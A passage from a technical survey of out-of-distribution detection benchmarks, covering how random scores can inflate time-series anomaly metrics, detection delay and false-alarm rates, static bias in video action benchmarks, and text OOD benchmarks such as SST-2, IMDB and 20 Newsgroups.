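| AUROC | 0.50 | 4% | 25% | 60% | N=11 |
| VUS-ROC | 0.60 | 4% | 25% | 60% | N=11 |
| PA%K, K=50 | 0.02 | 2% | 8% | 14% | Never |
| AUPR | 0.006 | 2% | 5% | 8% | Never |
| VUS-PR | 0.009 | 2% | 5% | 8% | Never |

None of the replacement metrics could be gamed with a single run, but affiliation-F1 could be gamed by taking the best of three runs, because it barely dropped even when a detector's flags were misplaced by four times the length of the anomaly. In an artificial example by Liu and Paparrizos, an alarm that came too early and missed the anomaly completely still had an affiliation-F1 of 0.95.

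AUROC is vulnerable to smooth random scores because each series has only one anomaly. A random walk changes gradually, so its values tend to be high or low together across the whole anomaly. The anomaly then acts as a single independent positive example, and AUROC varies widely around 0.5. Random walks were the most effective attack on AUROC. Lyu applies this explanation to random scores in general, but it doesn't hold for pure noise. Noise scores each of the anomaly's 100 points independently, so the variation averages out and AUROC would nearly always fall between 0.44 and 0.56.

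If the anomaly is equally likely to fall at any percentile of a random walk, each walk has a 10% chance of an AUROC above 0.9. The best of ten walks then exceeds 0.9 with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. This rough estimate is close to the measured rate. The full set of attempts, which contains ten walks per series, exploited AUROC on 60% of the series.

The same luck earns a low score under a precision-recall metric. In a typical series of 30,000 points with a 100-point anomaly, a random walk with an AUROC of 0.9 scores about 10% of normal points, or 3,000, above the anomaly. A threshold low enough to catch the anomaly then flags about 3,100 points, of which only about 100 are correct, so precision is about 3%. To score well, a detector has to rank the anomaly above nearly all of those 3,000 points. Real detectors also show a gap between the metrics. On TSB-AD's single-channel series, Park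 and Kang's detector PaAno has a VUS-ROC of 0.89 but a VUS-PR of 0.53.

Random scores can sometimes exploit even precision-recall metrics. On Numenta's data, where anomalies are more common, the best of 41 attempts exploited VUS-PR on 25% of the series. On a set of server recordings where the real detectors did very well, random scores hardly ever exploited any VUS metric.

Lyu's procedure also makes cheating easier than usual, because it picks the best attempt separately for each series. A researcher who had to choose one seed for the whole archive would gain much less. Under the same rough assumption about random walks, the best of 41 runs would average an AUROC of only about 0.54 over 250 series. The danger is greatest in papers that test on a few long recordings or choose the best run for each dataset.

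### Detection delay and false alarms per hour

All of these metrics judge a list of scores, but an operator receives alarms. Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the first alarm. If $t^*$ is when the fault starts, $S_t$ the score at time $t$ and $\lambda$ the threshold, the delay is

$$D = \min\{t \geq t^* : S_t \geq \lambda\} - t^*.$$

The hourly false alarm rate is the number of separate false alarms divided by the hours of monitoring. Counting them requires a rule for when neighbouring flags belong to the same alarm.

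AUROC pooled over timesteps measures neither quantity, since shuffling the timesteps would not change it. Suppose two detectors score every second of a recording with 9,000 normal seconds and ten faults of 100 seconds each. Both give a high score to 900 of the 1,000 faulty seconds and 90 of the normal ones, and a low score to the rest.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC | 0.945 | 0.945 |
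| Seconds missed | One entire fault | The first ten seconds of every fault |
| Faults found | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delay when found | 0 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Normal seconds flagged | One block of 90 seconds | 90 isolated seconds |
| False alarms per hour | 0.4 | 32 |

Pooling also gives long faults more weight. A fault that lasts 1,000 seconds counts as much as a hundred ten-second faults, even if the short ones are more dangerous.

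Results from the simulated lander show that a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise alarms late. *OOD-RL-Bench* records a delay of 334 timesteps, the time left in the run, when a detector never raises an alarm. PEDM, which predicts the craft's next state, had the highest average AUROC under the matched-time comparison, but its average delay of 272 timesteps was the longest of the eight detectors. On scaled dynamics, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and a delay of 297 timesteps, while window statistics had an AUROC of 0.899 and a delay of 27 timesteps.

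Much of this difference comes from the thresholds. PEDM's threshold was the highest score it had given to any clean validation data, while most other detectors used a high percentile of their clean scores, which is easier to exceed. A detector can also have a short delay by accident. When movements changed only after the main engine fired, the fastest detector had a delay of 146 timesteps but an AUROC of 0.470, slightly worse than chance, so many of its alarms were probably unrelated to the fault. Delays are comparable only between detectors with the same false alarm rate.

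Mittag and colleagues report each detector's delay and how often it raises an alarm in clean runs. If a run ends without an alarm, they treat the delay as censored, meaning its true value is unknown but longer than the run. They count each trained agent as one observation in their statistics because timesteps from the same agent aren't independent.

In *costream*, Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 145 falls by 41 people who wore a motion sensor on the lower back. Each recording lasts 20 minutes, with the fall near the middle. Researchers usually cut out a window around each fall and some windows without one, and test whether a classifier can tell them apart. This test can't measure false alarms per hour because the windows don't form a continuous recording.

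Aderinola and colleagues instead moved a window through each recording one second at a time and merged alarms less than a minute apart. At the standard threshold, the best classifier detected 75% of falls with 0.35 false alarms per hour. At a lower threshold, it detected 94% but gave 3.41 false alarms per hour. If those rates held all day, the wearer would get about eight false alarms a day at the standard threshold and 82 at the lower one.

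The best classifier also differed between the two ways of testing in six of 20 combinations of window length and data split, partly because some classifiers make their mistakes in bursts. A ResNet wrongly flagged about six windows for every false alarm, compared with about one for the best classifier. The usual test counts such a burst as about six errors, although the wearer would notice only one alarm.

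Alarm counts ignore how long each alarm lasts. Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, studied seizure detection in newborns, where many researchers count a seizure as found if any alarm overlaps it. By that rule, a detector that sounds continuously would find every seizure, and it might register only one false alarm. Specificity, the share of normal time without an alarm, accounts for duration, but it can be misleadingly high when seizures are rare. A specificity of 99% still allows about 14 minutes of false alarms a day, which could be one long alarm or hundreds of short ones. *SzCORE* (2024), a set of standards for testing seizure detectors, therefore calls for scoring every second of a recording as well as whole seizures, and for reporting false alarms per day.

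## Video benchmarks and the role of static appearance

Researchers test OOD detection on video in three main ways. Open-set action recognition applies open-set recognition to short clips that each show one action. In open-set temporal action localisation, the system must find where each action starts and ends in a long, untrimmed video before classifying it as known or unknown. Video anomaly detection looks for abnormal events in surveillance footage.

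In all three tasks, a single frame shows the place, the objects and the people, so a classifier trained on clips of swimming may learn to recognise pools. A detector built on that classifier could then flag fencing as out-of-distribution because the picture contains no water, and it would get a high AUROC without using movement. Researchers call this reliance on unmoving cues "static bias".

### Unknown actions from another dataset

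Bao, Yu and Kong (2021), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition*, set up a test that later papers reuse. A classifier learns the 101 actions of UCF-101, a collection of YouTube clips. The test mixes held-out UCF-101 clips with clips from HMDB-51, which has 51 classes, or from MiT-v2, which has 305 classes and 30,500 test clips. The detector should accept the UCF-101 clips and reject the rest.

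Their own detector, DEAR, has a network output a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ classes. The class probabilities $\hat{p}_k$ and the uncertainty $u$, which serves as the OOD score, are

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (e_k + 1).$$

With no evidence for any class, $S = K$ and the uncertainty is 1. With 101 classes and total evidence of 909, $S$ is 1,010 and the uncertainty falls to 0.1.

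To reduce static bias, Bao and colleagues' method, DEAR, uses two helper branches during training but not at test time. One receives the clip's features in shuffled order, and the other uses two-dimensional filters, which process each frame separately. Training pushes the main branch towards features that are statistically independent of the helpers' features and therefore depend on the order of frames. With SlowFast, a common video network, DEAR had an AUROC of 0.829 on HMDB-51 and 0.870 on MiT-v2, compared with 0.792 and 0.829 for softmax confidence.

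One problem with these figures is that the OOD set contains some known classes, as many of the image sets do. Both UCF-101 and HMDB-51 include archery, for example. Bao and colleagues left overlapping classes in the test, expecting only a few. When Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) paired the same two datasets for the later benchmark *MultiOOD*, they removed 31 of UCF-101's 101 classes because of overlap with HMDB-51.

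Another problem, reported in *SOAR* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2023), is that DEAR's AUROC was calculated from yes-or-no decisions at one threshold instead of from the scores themselves. *SOAR* recalculates the results for I3D, another video network. DEAR's lead over Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with random parts switched off, shrank from 0.020 to 0.010 on HMDB-51. On MiT-v2, a lead of 0.024 became a deficit of 0.001.

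The recalculated baseline is hard to believe. Zhai and colleagues give an AUROC of 0.443 for softmax confidence on HMDB-51, while the original figure, computed at a single threshold, was 0.757. At that threshold, the catch rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by 0.514, so the area under the full curve must be at least 0.514, which is more than the recalculated 0.443. Either the two classifiers differed greatly or one calculation is wrong. A third paper, *What Can We Learn from Harry Potter?* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), reports 0.639 on the same pair of datasets with an ordinary classifier and a different network.

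### MultiOOD

*MultiOOD* has five action datasets with more than 85,000 clips in total. Besides the video, it provides optical flow, the apparent motion between frames. Three of the datasets also have sound.

For near-OOD tests, Dong and colleagues split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown. For far-OOD tests, they use HMDB51 or Kinetics-600 as ID and the other datasets as OOD, after removing shared classes. One of the OOD datasets is HAC, in which humans, animals and cartoon figures perform seven actions.

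Their training method, Agree-to-Disagree, starts from an observation about HMDB51. They trained one classifier on video and another on flow, and measured the total absolute difference between the two sets of class probabilities, which can't exceed 2. It averaged 0.63 on known actions and 1.42 on unknown ones. The method tries to widen that gap:

1. Train a video classifier, a flow classifier and a joint classifier to name the correct action.
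2. For each training clip, delete the probability of the correct class from the video and flow predictions, leaving $\bar{p}^1$ and $\bar{p}^2$.
3. Reward the networks for making the remaining probabilities differ, as measured by the Hellinger distance

$$D(\bar{p}^1, \bar{p}^2) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \Big(\sqrt{\bar{p}^1_i} - \sqrt{\bar{p}^2_i}\Big)^2}.$$

4. At test time, compute an ordinary OOD score, such as MSP, from the joint classifier.

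The two classifiers agree on the correct class for a known action but differ in their second-ranked classes. An unknown action belongs to none of the known classes, so their predictions for it should differ. NP-Mix, an optional addition, creates artificial outliers by blending the features of clips from neighbouring classes, and trains the classifiers to disagree on those too.

The table gives near-OOD results for MSP with video and flow. FPR95 follows the ID-side convention.

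| Dataset | Known / unknown classes | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC | FPR95 | AUROC, Agree-to-Disagree | FPR95, Agree-to-Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 50 / 51 | 99.2% | 0.957 | 22.1% | 0.982 | 7.1% |
| HMDB51 | 25 / 26 | 89.3% | 0.877 | 44.7% | 0.884 | 38.8% |
| Kinetics-600 | 129 / 100 | 80.1% | 0.762 | 64.1% | 0.765 | 63.0% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 4 / 4 | 71.5% | 0.676 | 76.3% | 0.710 | 66.2% |

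The method improves detection a lot on UCF101, where it was already good, but hardly at all on Kinetics-600, the largest dataset. The Mahalanobis distance did very well on the UCR and UEA archives but is unreliable on video. With ordinary training it reaches 0.971 on UCF101 but 0.430 on EPIC-Kitchens and 0.358 on Kinetics-600, well below chance.

A comparison on HMDB51 separates the value of the extra signal from that of the special training. These results use the energy score.

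| Signals at test time | Training | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Flow only | 0.755 | 71.5% |
| Video | Video only | 0.831 | 64.1% |
| Video | Both signals, Agree-to-Disagree and NP-Mix | 0.865 | 53.4% |
| Video and flow | Both signals, ordinary | 0.875 | 43.4% |
| Video and flow | Both signals, Agree-to-Disagree | 0.888 | 39.2% |
| Video and flow | Both signals, Agree-to-Disagree and NP-Mix | 0.889 | 36.4% |

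Adding optical flow raises AUROC by 0.043, about three times the further gain from the special training. But flow seems redundant once sound is available. On Kinetics-600, video and sound together reach 0.767 with ordinary training, and adding flow gives 0.766. On EPIC-Kitchens, adding flow lowers AUROC from 0.736 to 0.724. Motion may still matter, because the video network takes many frames as input and can detect movement without flow.

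Far-OOD clips aren't always much easier to detect than near-OOD ones. With HMDB51 as ID and ordinary training, the energy score reaches 0.977 on EPIC-Kitchens, whose first-person kitchen footage looks unlike almost anything else in the benchmark. It reaches only 0.880 on UCF101, about the same as on HMDB51's hidden classes.

Dong and colleagues started from video and flow networks already trained on Kinetics-400. Most Kinetics-400 classes reappear in Kinetics-600, so many of the hidden Kinetics actions treated as "unknown" were probably labelled classes in that earlier training. DEAR's networks were also pretrained on Kinetics-400.

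### Unknown actions in untrimmed video

Surveillance and sports recordings are long videos that haven't been cut into clips. In *OpenTAL*, Bao, Yu and Kong (2022) used THUMOS14 to build the first open-set test for such videos. THUMOS14 has 20 sports actions in 200 training and 212 test videos. They randomly chose 15 actions as known and five as unknown, and repeated this to get three splits. They took further unknown actions from ActivityNet1.3, after removing the 14 of its 200 classes that overlap with THUMOS14.

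The training videos contain the five unknown actions without labels, so an ordinary system learns to treat them as background, like shots of the crowd. OpenTAL therefore makes two decisions about each stretch of video it proposes as an action. It classifies the stretch as background if its "actionness" score is below 0.5. Otherwise, it calculates the same evidential uncertainty as DEAR and labels the action unknown if the uncertainty is too high. To train the actionness score, it uses labelled actions as positive examples and only the least action-like unlabelled stretches as negative ones.

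A proposed stretch of video counts as correctly located if its temporal intersection over union with a real action is high enough. This is the time that both cover divided by the time that either covers. If an action lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the system proposes seconds 12 to 24, the value is 8/14, or 0.57. The main results use a threshold of 0.3 on THUMOS14 and 0.5 on ActivityNet1.3.

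| Method | AUROC, THUMOS14 unknowns | AUROC, ActivityNet1.3 unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.547 | 0.570 |
| Evidential uncertainty alone | 0.641 | 0.628 |
| OpenTAL | 0.783 | 0.830 |
| UAAN | 0.803 | 0.833 |

Separating actions from background matters most for AUROC. Without the actionness score, OpenTAL's AUROC on THUMOS14 drops to 0.581.

Here, AUROC and the paper's additional metric, the open set detection rate, cover only actions that the system has located. The open set detection rate also checks whether known actions get the right label. Neither metric counts an unknown action that the system mistakes for background, so a safety monitor could score well while missing most of the events it was supposed to report.

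The random splits also differ in how much the scenery reveals about whether a class is known. In two of them, both diving classes are unknown, and no known class takes place in water. In the third, long jump, pole vault, javelin and shot put are unknown while high jump, hammer and discus are known, so the same kind of stadium appears in both known and unknown classes. In two of the splits, one of cricket bowling and cricket batting is known and the other is unknown. Bao and colleagues found that ROC curves varied much more between splits than between overlap thresholds, but the averages in the table do not show this.

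Fang, Easwaran and Genest (2024) introduce the detector UAAN in *Uncertainty-Guided Appearance-Motion Association Network for Out-of-Distribution Action Detection*. It tracks objects in each frame and processes their appearance and motion in separate branches before combining them. Fang and colleagues argue that motion alone doesn't reliably distinguish actions. High jump and long jump both involve a run and a leap, and the clearest difference is that one has a bar and the other a sandpit. This is a fair objection to treating every static cue as a flaw, because an object can be part of what defines an action.

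UAAN outperforms OpenTAL by only 0.019 on THUMOS14 and 0.003 on ActivityNet1.3. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across splits, and its mean AUROC for THUMOS14 is higher than all five values used to calculate it.

### Surveillance footage and video-language models

Surveillance benchmarks usually train a detector on normal footage and test whether it flags abnormal events. When the camera is fixed, normal and abnormal events share the same background, so the background can't distinguish them, but the objects in a frame still can. In UCSD Ped2, a popular dataset of a pedestrian walkway, most abnormal events are bicycles, skateboarders or small vehicles, so a detector that recognises unfamiliar objects in single frames can find many of them. UBnormal, a set of computer-generated surveillance scenes, is closer to open-set recognition because its training set includes abnormal events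 of different types from those in the test set.

Sun and colleagues instead used abnormal surveillance clips as training examples on which a classifier should be unsure. They collected 7,818 "atypical" clips, including 1,103 from surveillance datasets and others of science fiction, animation, accidents and stage performances. Adding these to UCF101 for training raised AUROC from 0.639 to 0.694 on HMDB51 and from 0.649 to 0.740 on MiT-v2. Adding clips from Diving48, which show different dive movements but look much alike in still frames, raised it by only 0.010 and 0.005. The atypical clips may help more because their appearance is more varied, although the diving clips also cover a much narrower range of activities.

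Work on video-language models has begun to include rejecting inputs. *Not All Inputs Are Valid* (2026) introduces a task in which a system receives a video and a written query, then finds the matching moment or rejects the query if it is unrelated to the video. This differs from OOD detection, since a request to find a penalty kick in a cookery video is invalid even if the model's training data were full of both football and cooking. *T-QPM* (2026) addresses OOD detection with vision-language models, but the inputs it describes are images rather than clips. The word "temporal" in its title refers to changes in the data over the months or years after training.

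### Evidence of static bias

The most direct evidence that scenery affects these scores comes from Zhai and colleagues. They took a network trained to recognise places and used it to compare each test clip with the UCF101 training clips. If $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the place features of test clip $i$ and training clip $j$, scaled to length 1, the scene distance of a group of $L$ test clips is

$$d = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \min_j \, (1 - u_i \cdot v_j).$$

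A group with a small $d$ takes place in settings that closely resemble some training clip.

They divided the known test clips into 20 groups by scene distance, with the same mix of classes in each, and tested each group against the same unknown clips from MiT-v2. AUROC fell as the scenes in the known clips became less familiar. When they divided the unknown clips instead, AUROC rose as the scenes became less familiar. For every method, including DEAR, the correlation between scene distance and AUROC was stronger than 0.7.

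SOAR is designed to remove scenery from the detector's features. One added network reconstructs the background from those features, and another classifies the type of place. The main network is trained to make both fail. In the paper that introduced SOAR, these additions raised an evidential detector's AUROC on MiT-v2 from 0.917 to 0.946. Without them, AUROC changed by about 0.008 for each 0.01 change in scene distance. With SOAR, it changed by about 0.005 when the known clips varied and 0.004 when the unknown clips varied, so much of the dependence remained.

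The experiment shows a correlation that scenery may not fully explain. A person playing the guitar on a mountain may also hold it unusually or be further from the camera, and an unknown action in an unfamiliar place may also involve less familiar movements. Bao and colleagues' evidence is more anecdotal. DEAR most often misclassified the HMDB-51 class "shoot ball" as archery, which they attribute to large areas of grass in both, but they didn't test this by changing the grass.

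Another experiment keeps the action but changes almost everything around it. Bao and colleagues trained classifiers on ten classes from Kinetics and tested them on the same classes in Mimetics, where people mime the actions, such as by "surfing" indoors. Zhai and colleagues repeated the test.

| Classifier | Accuracy, Kinetics | Accuracy, Mimetics |
|---|---|---|
| DEAR without its debiasing step | 91.2% | 26.6% |
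| DEAR | 91.2% | 34.4% |
| SOAR | 92.4% | 37.2% |

Random guessing would give about 10%. The drop is very large, and the debiasing methods recover only a little of it. But someone miming surfing also has no surfboard and may exaggerate the movement, so the missing scenery can't account for the whole drop. The test also measures classification rather than out-of-distribution detection.

EPIC-Kitchens provides weaker but useful evidence about the role of static appearance. All the *MultiOOD* clips from this dataset come from one participant, and participants filmed in their own kitchens, so known and unknown actions share a setting. MSP's AUROC is 0.676 on EPIC-Kitchens, against 0.957 on UCF101. The shared setting probably makes unknown actions harder to detect, but so does the classifier's low accuracy on known actions, which is only 71.5%.

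### Controls for static appearance

Four changes to a test would reveal much more about what a detector uses:

| Control | What changes | Expected result if the detector relies on static cues |
|---|---|---|
| Single-frame baseline | The detector gets one frame from each clip | AUROC hardly falls |
| Shuffled or reversed frames | The frames stay the same but their order changes | AUROC hardly changes |
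| Known action, new scene | The action stays the same but the background changes | More false alarms |
| New action, known scene | The unknown action takes place somewhere familiar | More missed detections |

A single-frame baseline requires the least compute of these. *MultiOOD* compares video-only and flow-only detectors, but its video-only detector still uses many frames. The best baseline would be a separate image classifier trained on single frames. Feeding a video network one repeated frame is less informative, because the network may produce odd scores simply because it was not trained on motionless clips.

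Shuffling frames has a similar weakness, because the picture jumps in a way that no real video does. Reversing a clip keeps the movement smooth, but the result may show an ordinary action, as when a cupboard opening becomes a cupboard closing. That can be an advantage if "open" is a known class and "close" is not. A clip and its reversal contain the same frames, so a detector that ignores order gives both the same score, and its AUROC must be 0.5. A higher AUROC would show that the detector uses order. The test works only for actions that look natural in reverse, which excludes pouring water.

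Research on action classification already has tools for changing the scene. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (2022) describes two kinds of artificial video. The first keeps the moving person and replaces the background. The second repeats a single frame of the first, which removes all motion. If a classifier still classifies the action correctly in the second kind, it must be using the person's appearance or pose, because the original background and the motion are both gone.

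*Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) uses a toolkit that also produces videos with the people erased. One of its measures divides accuracy on these background-only videos by accuracy on the originals. Another counts how often the classifier's wrong answer on a video with a swapped background was the action that belonged to the new background.

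When a video is edited to place a person in a new scene, a detector might flag it because of rough edges around the person. An OOD test should therefore also paste people performing known actions onto other familiar backgrounds. If the false-alarm rate is as high on these videos as on those with new scenes, the detector is responding to the editing rather than the new scene.

Removing appearance altogether leaves too little information to detect some unknown actions. *Navigating Open Set Scenarios for Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2023) uses only the positions of a person's joints, which don't record scenery or objects. In one of its splits of household activities, drinking from a cup and from a glass are unknown, while drinking from a can and from a bottle are known. The arm movements are nearly the same, so a detector has little information to distinguish them.

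Zhai and colleagues varied the scenery of the known clips or the unknown clips, but not both at once. Their groups of clips could support a sharper test that pairs known actions in the least familiar places with unknown actions in the most familiar ones. A detector that responded only to scenery would rank nearly every pair incorrectly and have an AUROC close to 0, while one that responded only to the action would do as well as on any other pairing.

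## Text classification benchmarks

Vocabulary can reveal the source of a text, as scenery can for a video clip. A detector for a film-review classifier could flag a banking request just because it contains no words about films. How much this matters depends on where the OOD texts come from. Lang and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them: hold out some classes of a dataset, take texts from another dataset, or have people write or label texts for the purpose.

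Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, noted that researchers don't agree on which datasets to use, and used an extended version of an earlier collection. The table lists common choices, with average text lengths from Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*.

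| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Posts to online discussion groups | 20 topics | 219–407, depending on the subject |
| News Category | HuffPost headlines | 42 topics | 10 |
| IMDB | Film reviews | Positive, negative | 231 |
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | Positive, negative | 10 |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | Positive, negative | 133 |
| MNLI, SNLI | Pairs of sentences | The first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither | Not given |
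| RTE | Pairs of sentences | The first implies the second or doesn't | Not given |
| CLINC150 | Requests to a digital assistant | 150 intents, such as transferring money | Not given |

### Fourteen pairs sorted by type of shift

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora et al.) tests its prediction that confidence-based detection misses background shifts, using 14 pairs of ID and OOD data. Two pairs have a semantic shift, with OOD texts from held-out classes. The other 12 have mainly a background shift, and each pairs two datasets that share a task but differ in subject or style.

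For each pair, they fine-tuned (trained further) two pretrained networks of similar size on the ID texts. RoBERTa served as the classifier for MSP, and GPT-2 as the language model for perplexity. They also trained a simple classifier on bags of words, which record the words in a text but not their order. This classifier learned from labelled OOD examples, which a real detector wouldn't have. The table shows eight of the pairs.

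| ID | OOD | Perplexity AUROC | MSP AUROC | Bag-of-words AUROC | Accuracy on ID | Accuracy on OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Background shift** | | | | | | |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.979 | 0.662 | 1.000 | 93.8% | 92.0% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 0.987 | 0.575 | 0.998 | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| IMDB | Yelp | 0.779 | 0.671 | 1.000 | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| SNLI | RTE | 0.946 | 0.787 | 0.998 | 90.1% | 67.5% |
| RTE | SNLI | 0.812 | 0.451 | 0.997 | 75.1% | 82.0% |
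| MNLI | RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 | 0.967 | 84.8% | 76.5% |
| **Semantic shift** | | | | | | |
| Five most common news topics | Other 36 topics | 0.602 | 0.789 | 0.720 | | |
| Four classes of Wikipedia article | Other ten classes | 0.754 | 0.888 | 0.996 | | |

Perplexity did better on all of the 12 background pairs except MNLI against RTE, and MSP did better on both semantic pairs. Two pairs are weak evidence that MSP is generally better for semantic shift, but a further experiment supports this. MSP's AUROC rose as Arora and colleagues moved more news topics from the ID to the OOD side.

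The bag-of-words classifier scored at least 0.967 on every background pair, so vocabulary alone is enough to separate them. A high score on these pairs is therefore no evidence that a detector uses the meaning of the texts, though this doesn't prove that perplexity or MSP relies on vocabulary. A high bag-of-words score is less suspicious under a semantic shift, since Wikipedia articles on different subjects use different words. The bag-of-words classifier did poorly on only one of the 14 pairs, the news topics. MSP beat it there, although Arora and colleagues had intended the classifier as an estimate of the best possible result.

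Some background shifts did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. The SST-2 classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp reviews than on its own test sentences. Withholding its answers on every Yelp review would gain little, because about 17 correct answers would be discarded for each wrong one. For SNLI against RTE, by contrast, accuracy fell by almost 23 points. MSP generally did better on pairs where accuracy fell further, with a rank correlation of about 0.83 across the 12 background pairs. Its AUROC of 0.575 on Yelp is therefore partly due to the classifier being confident and usually right on those reviews.

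Both scores performed poorly on most of eight further tests with texts designed to expose a classifier's weaknesses. The clearest exception was perplexity's 0.983 on sentence pairs generated from templates, where MSP reached 0.550. On IMDB reviews that people had edited slightly to reverse their sentiment, perplexity reached 0.535 and MSP 0.637. It is debatable whether a detector should flag these reviews, because they are still film reviews with known labels. In other tests, repeated phrases made perplexity misleading.

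### Why an untuned model can separate datasets but not topics

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) tested whether a detector needs any training on the in-distribution (ID) texts. They used pre-trained RoBERTa, without fine-tuning, to compute an embedding (a feature vector) for each text, then used Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances to detect out-of-distribution texts. They compared this with the same method applied to versions of RoBERTa fine-tuned to classify the ID texts.

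| ID | OOD | Untuned, Mahalanobis | Untuned, nearest neighbour | Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.922 |
| 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.953 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.961 | 0.951 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.996 | 0.967 | 0.893 | 0.865 |
| Some news topics | Other news topics | 0.550 | 0.816 | 0.877 | 0.925 |

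With 20 Newsgroups as ID, nearest-neighbour distance on the untuned network had an AUROC of 1.000 on six of the seven OOD datasets. Such tests are saturated, so they can't show whether a new detector is better than this one. They also don't require any knowledge of the ID classes, since this detector uses no labels.

The Mahalanobis AUROC fell to 0.550 on unseen topics from the same news dataset. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known headlines, the detector also accepted 93.9% of headlines on unseen topics, close to the 95% expected from a random score.

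The explanation is that an untuned RoBERTa clusters texts by source, regardless of their class. Uppaal and colleagues measured this using the angles between embeddings. In the news dataset, the centres of the known topics were about 3 degrees apart on average, while a typical headline was 9 degrees from the centre of its own topic. The topics therefore overlapped almost completely, and headlines on unseen topics fell into the same cluster. On average, these headlines were only 0.14 degrees further from the nearest centre than headlines on known topics.

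One round of fine-tuning moved the topic centres to about 89 degrees apart and widened the 0.14-degree gap to 12 degrees. This makes texts on unseen topics easier to detect but texts from other datasets harder to detect, because fine-tuning splits the single in-distribution cluster into one cluster per class, and texts from other datasets can then fall between them.

An untuned network can't replace the classifier, however, because its accuracy on the 20 newsgroup topics was 5.3%, about chance. A system would therefore need one network to detect out-of-distribution text and another to classify. Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise. With one training method, the Mahalanobis AUROC for 20 Newsgroups against RTE was 0.955 after one pass through the data and 0.919 after ten.

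Researchers still pair texts from different sources. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar et al., 2026) introduces a detector of harmful prompts and tests it with ordinary instructions as ID and separate collections of toxic or hateful text as OOD, so the two sets differ in source as well as in harmfulness.

### Eight detectors on the same texts

Baran and colleagues compared eight detectors on RoBERTa classifiers, with five training runs for each ID dataset. In their first set of tests, the ID data were headlines on seven news topics, and the OOD data ranged from headlines on other topics to texts in nine other languages. The table shows three of the eight detectors.

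| OOD texts | MSP | Energy score | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines on ten other topics | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.801 |
| Tweets on similar topics | 0.748 | 0.848 | 0.929 |
| SST-2 | 0.842 | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Yelp | 0.953 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| IMDB | 0.966 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Other languages | 0.951 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Random words from headlines on the known topics | 0.590 | 0.601 | 0.676 |

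The nearest-neighbour distance did best on every row. Among real texts, unseen topics from the same source were again the hardest to detect. DICE, a method developed for images that also did poorly on time series, scored 0.582 on those topics.

The last row shows a failure that most text benchmarks can't detect. Baran and colleagues made nonsense headlines by drawing words at random from all the headlines on a known topic. Any reader would notice that they make no sense, but the best detector scored only 0.676. The classifier can still identify the topic from the words, so its confidence does little to identify the headlines as nonsense. Perplexity depends on word order and would probably do much better, but the comparison covers only scores computed from a trained classifier.

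This result also makes it harder to rank unfamiliar inputs from near to far. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) tests detectors of unfamiliar requests at four distances, from unseen classes in a familiar category, through other datasets, to gibberish. Gibberish made from familiar words would rank as far by meaning, but it was the hardest case for Baran and colleagues' detectors.

Their second set of tests separates the two kinds of shift. For semantic shift, they trained on newsgroup posts about one subject (computers, politics or sport) and tested on the other two. ViM, which combines a network's features with its raw outputs, scored between 0.973 and 0.986. As with the headlines, the unseen topics came from a single source, but they were far easier to detect. The newsgroup subjects are further apart, and a post of several hundred words gives a detector much more text than a ten-word headline.

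The background-shift tests paired IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp in every combination. The nearest-neighbour distance beat MSP on all six pairs, by 0.040 to 0.215. It also beat MSP on the semantic pairs, so a developer may not have to choose between a detector for new classes and one for new styles. Arora and colleagues' results had suggested that this choice was necessary.

Results from different papers are hard to combine, even for the same pair of datasets. With SST-2 as ID and Yelp as OOD, MSP has an AUROC of 0.575 in Arora and colleagues' study and 0.757 in Baran and colleagues', although both used the same size of RoBERTa. The difference is too large to be explained by random variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.022 in Baran and colleagues' study. The two studies also trained their classifiers for different lengths of time and split SST-2 differently.

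Colombo and colleagues saved classifiers at several points during training and found that detection usually got worse as training went on, even after accuracy had levelled off. Longer training affected FPR95 more than AUROC. Their own detector, TRUSTED, averages the features from all layers of the network and measures how central a text is among the training texts of its predicted class. Averaged over 1,440 combinations of datasets, networks and training runs, its AUROC was 0.970 and its FPR95 was 15.4%. With SST-2 as ID, the AUROC was still 0.938, but FPR95 was 30.7%.

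### CLINC150

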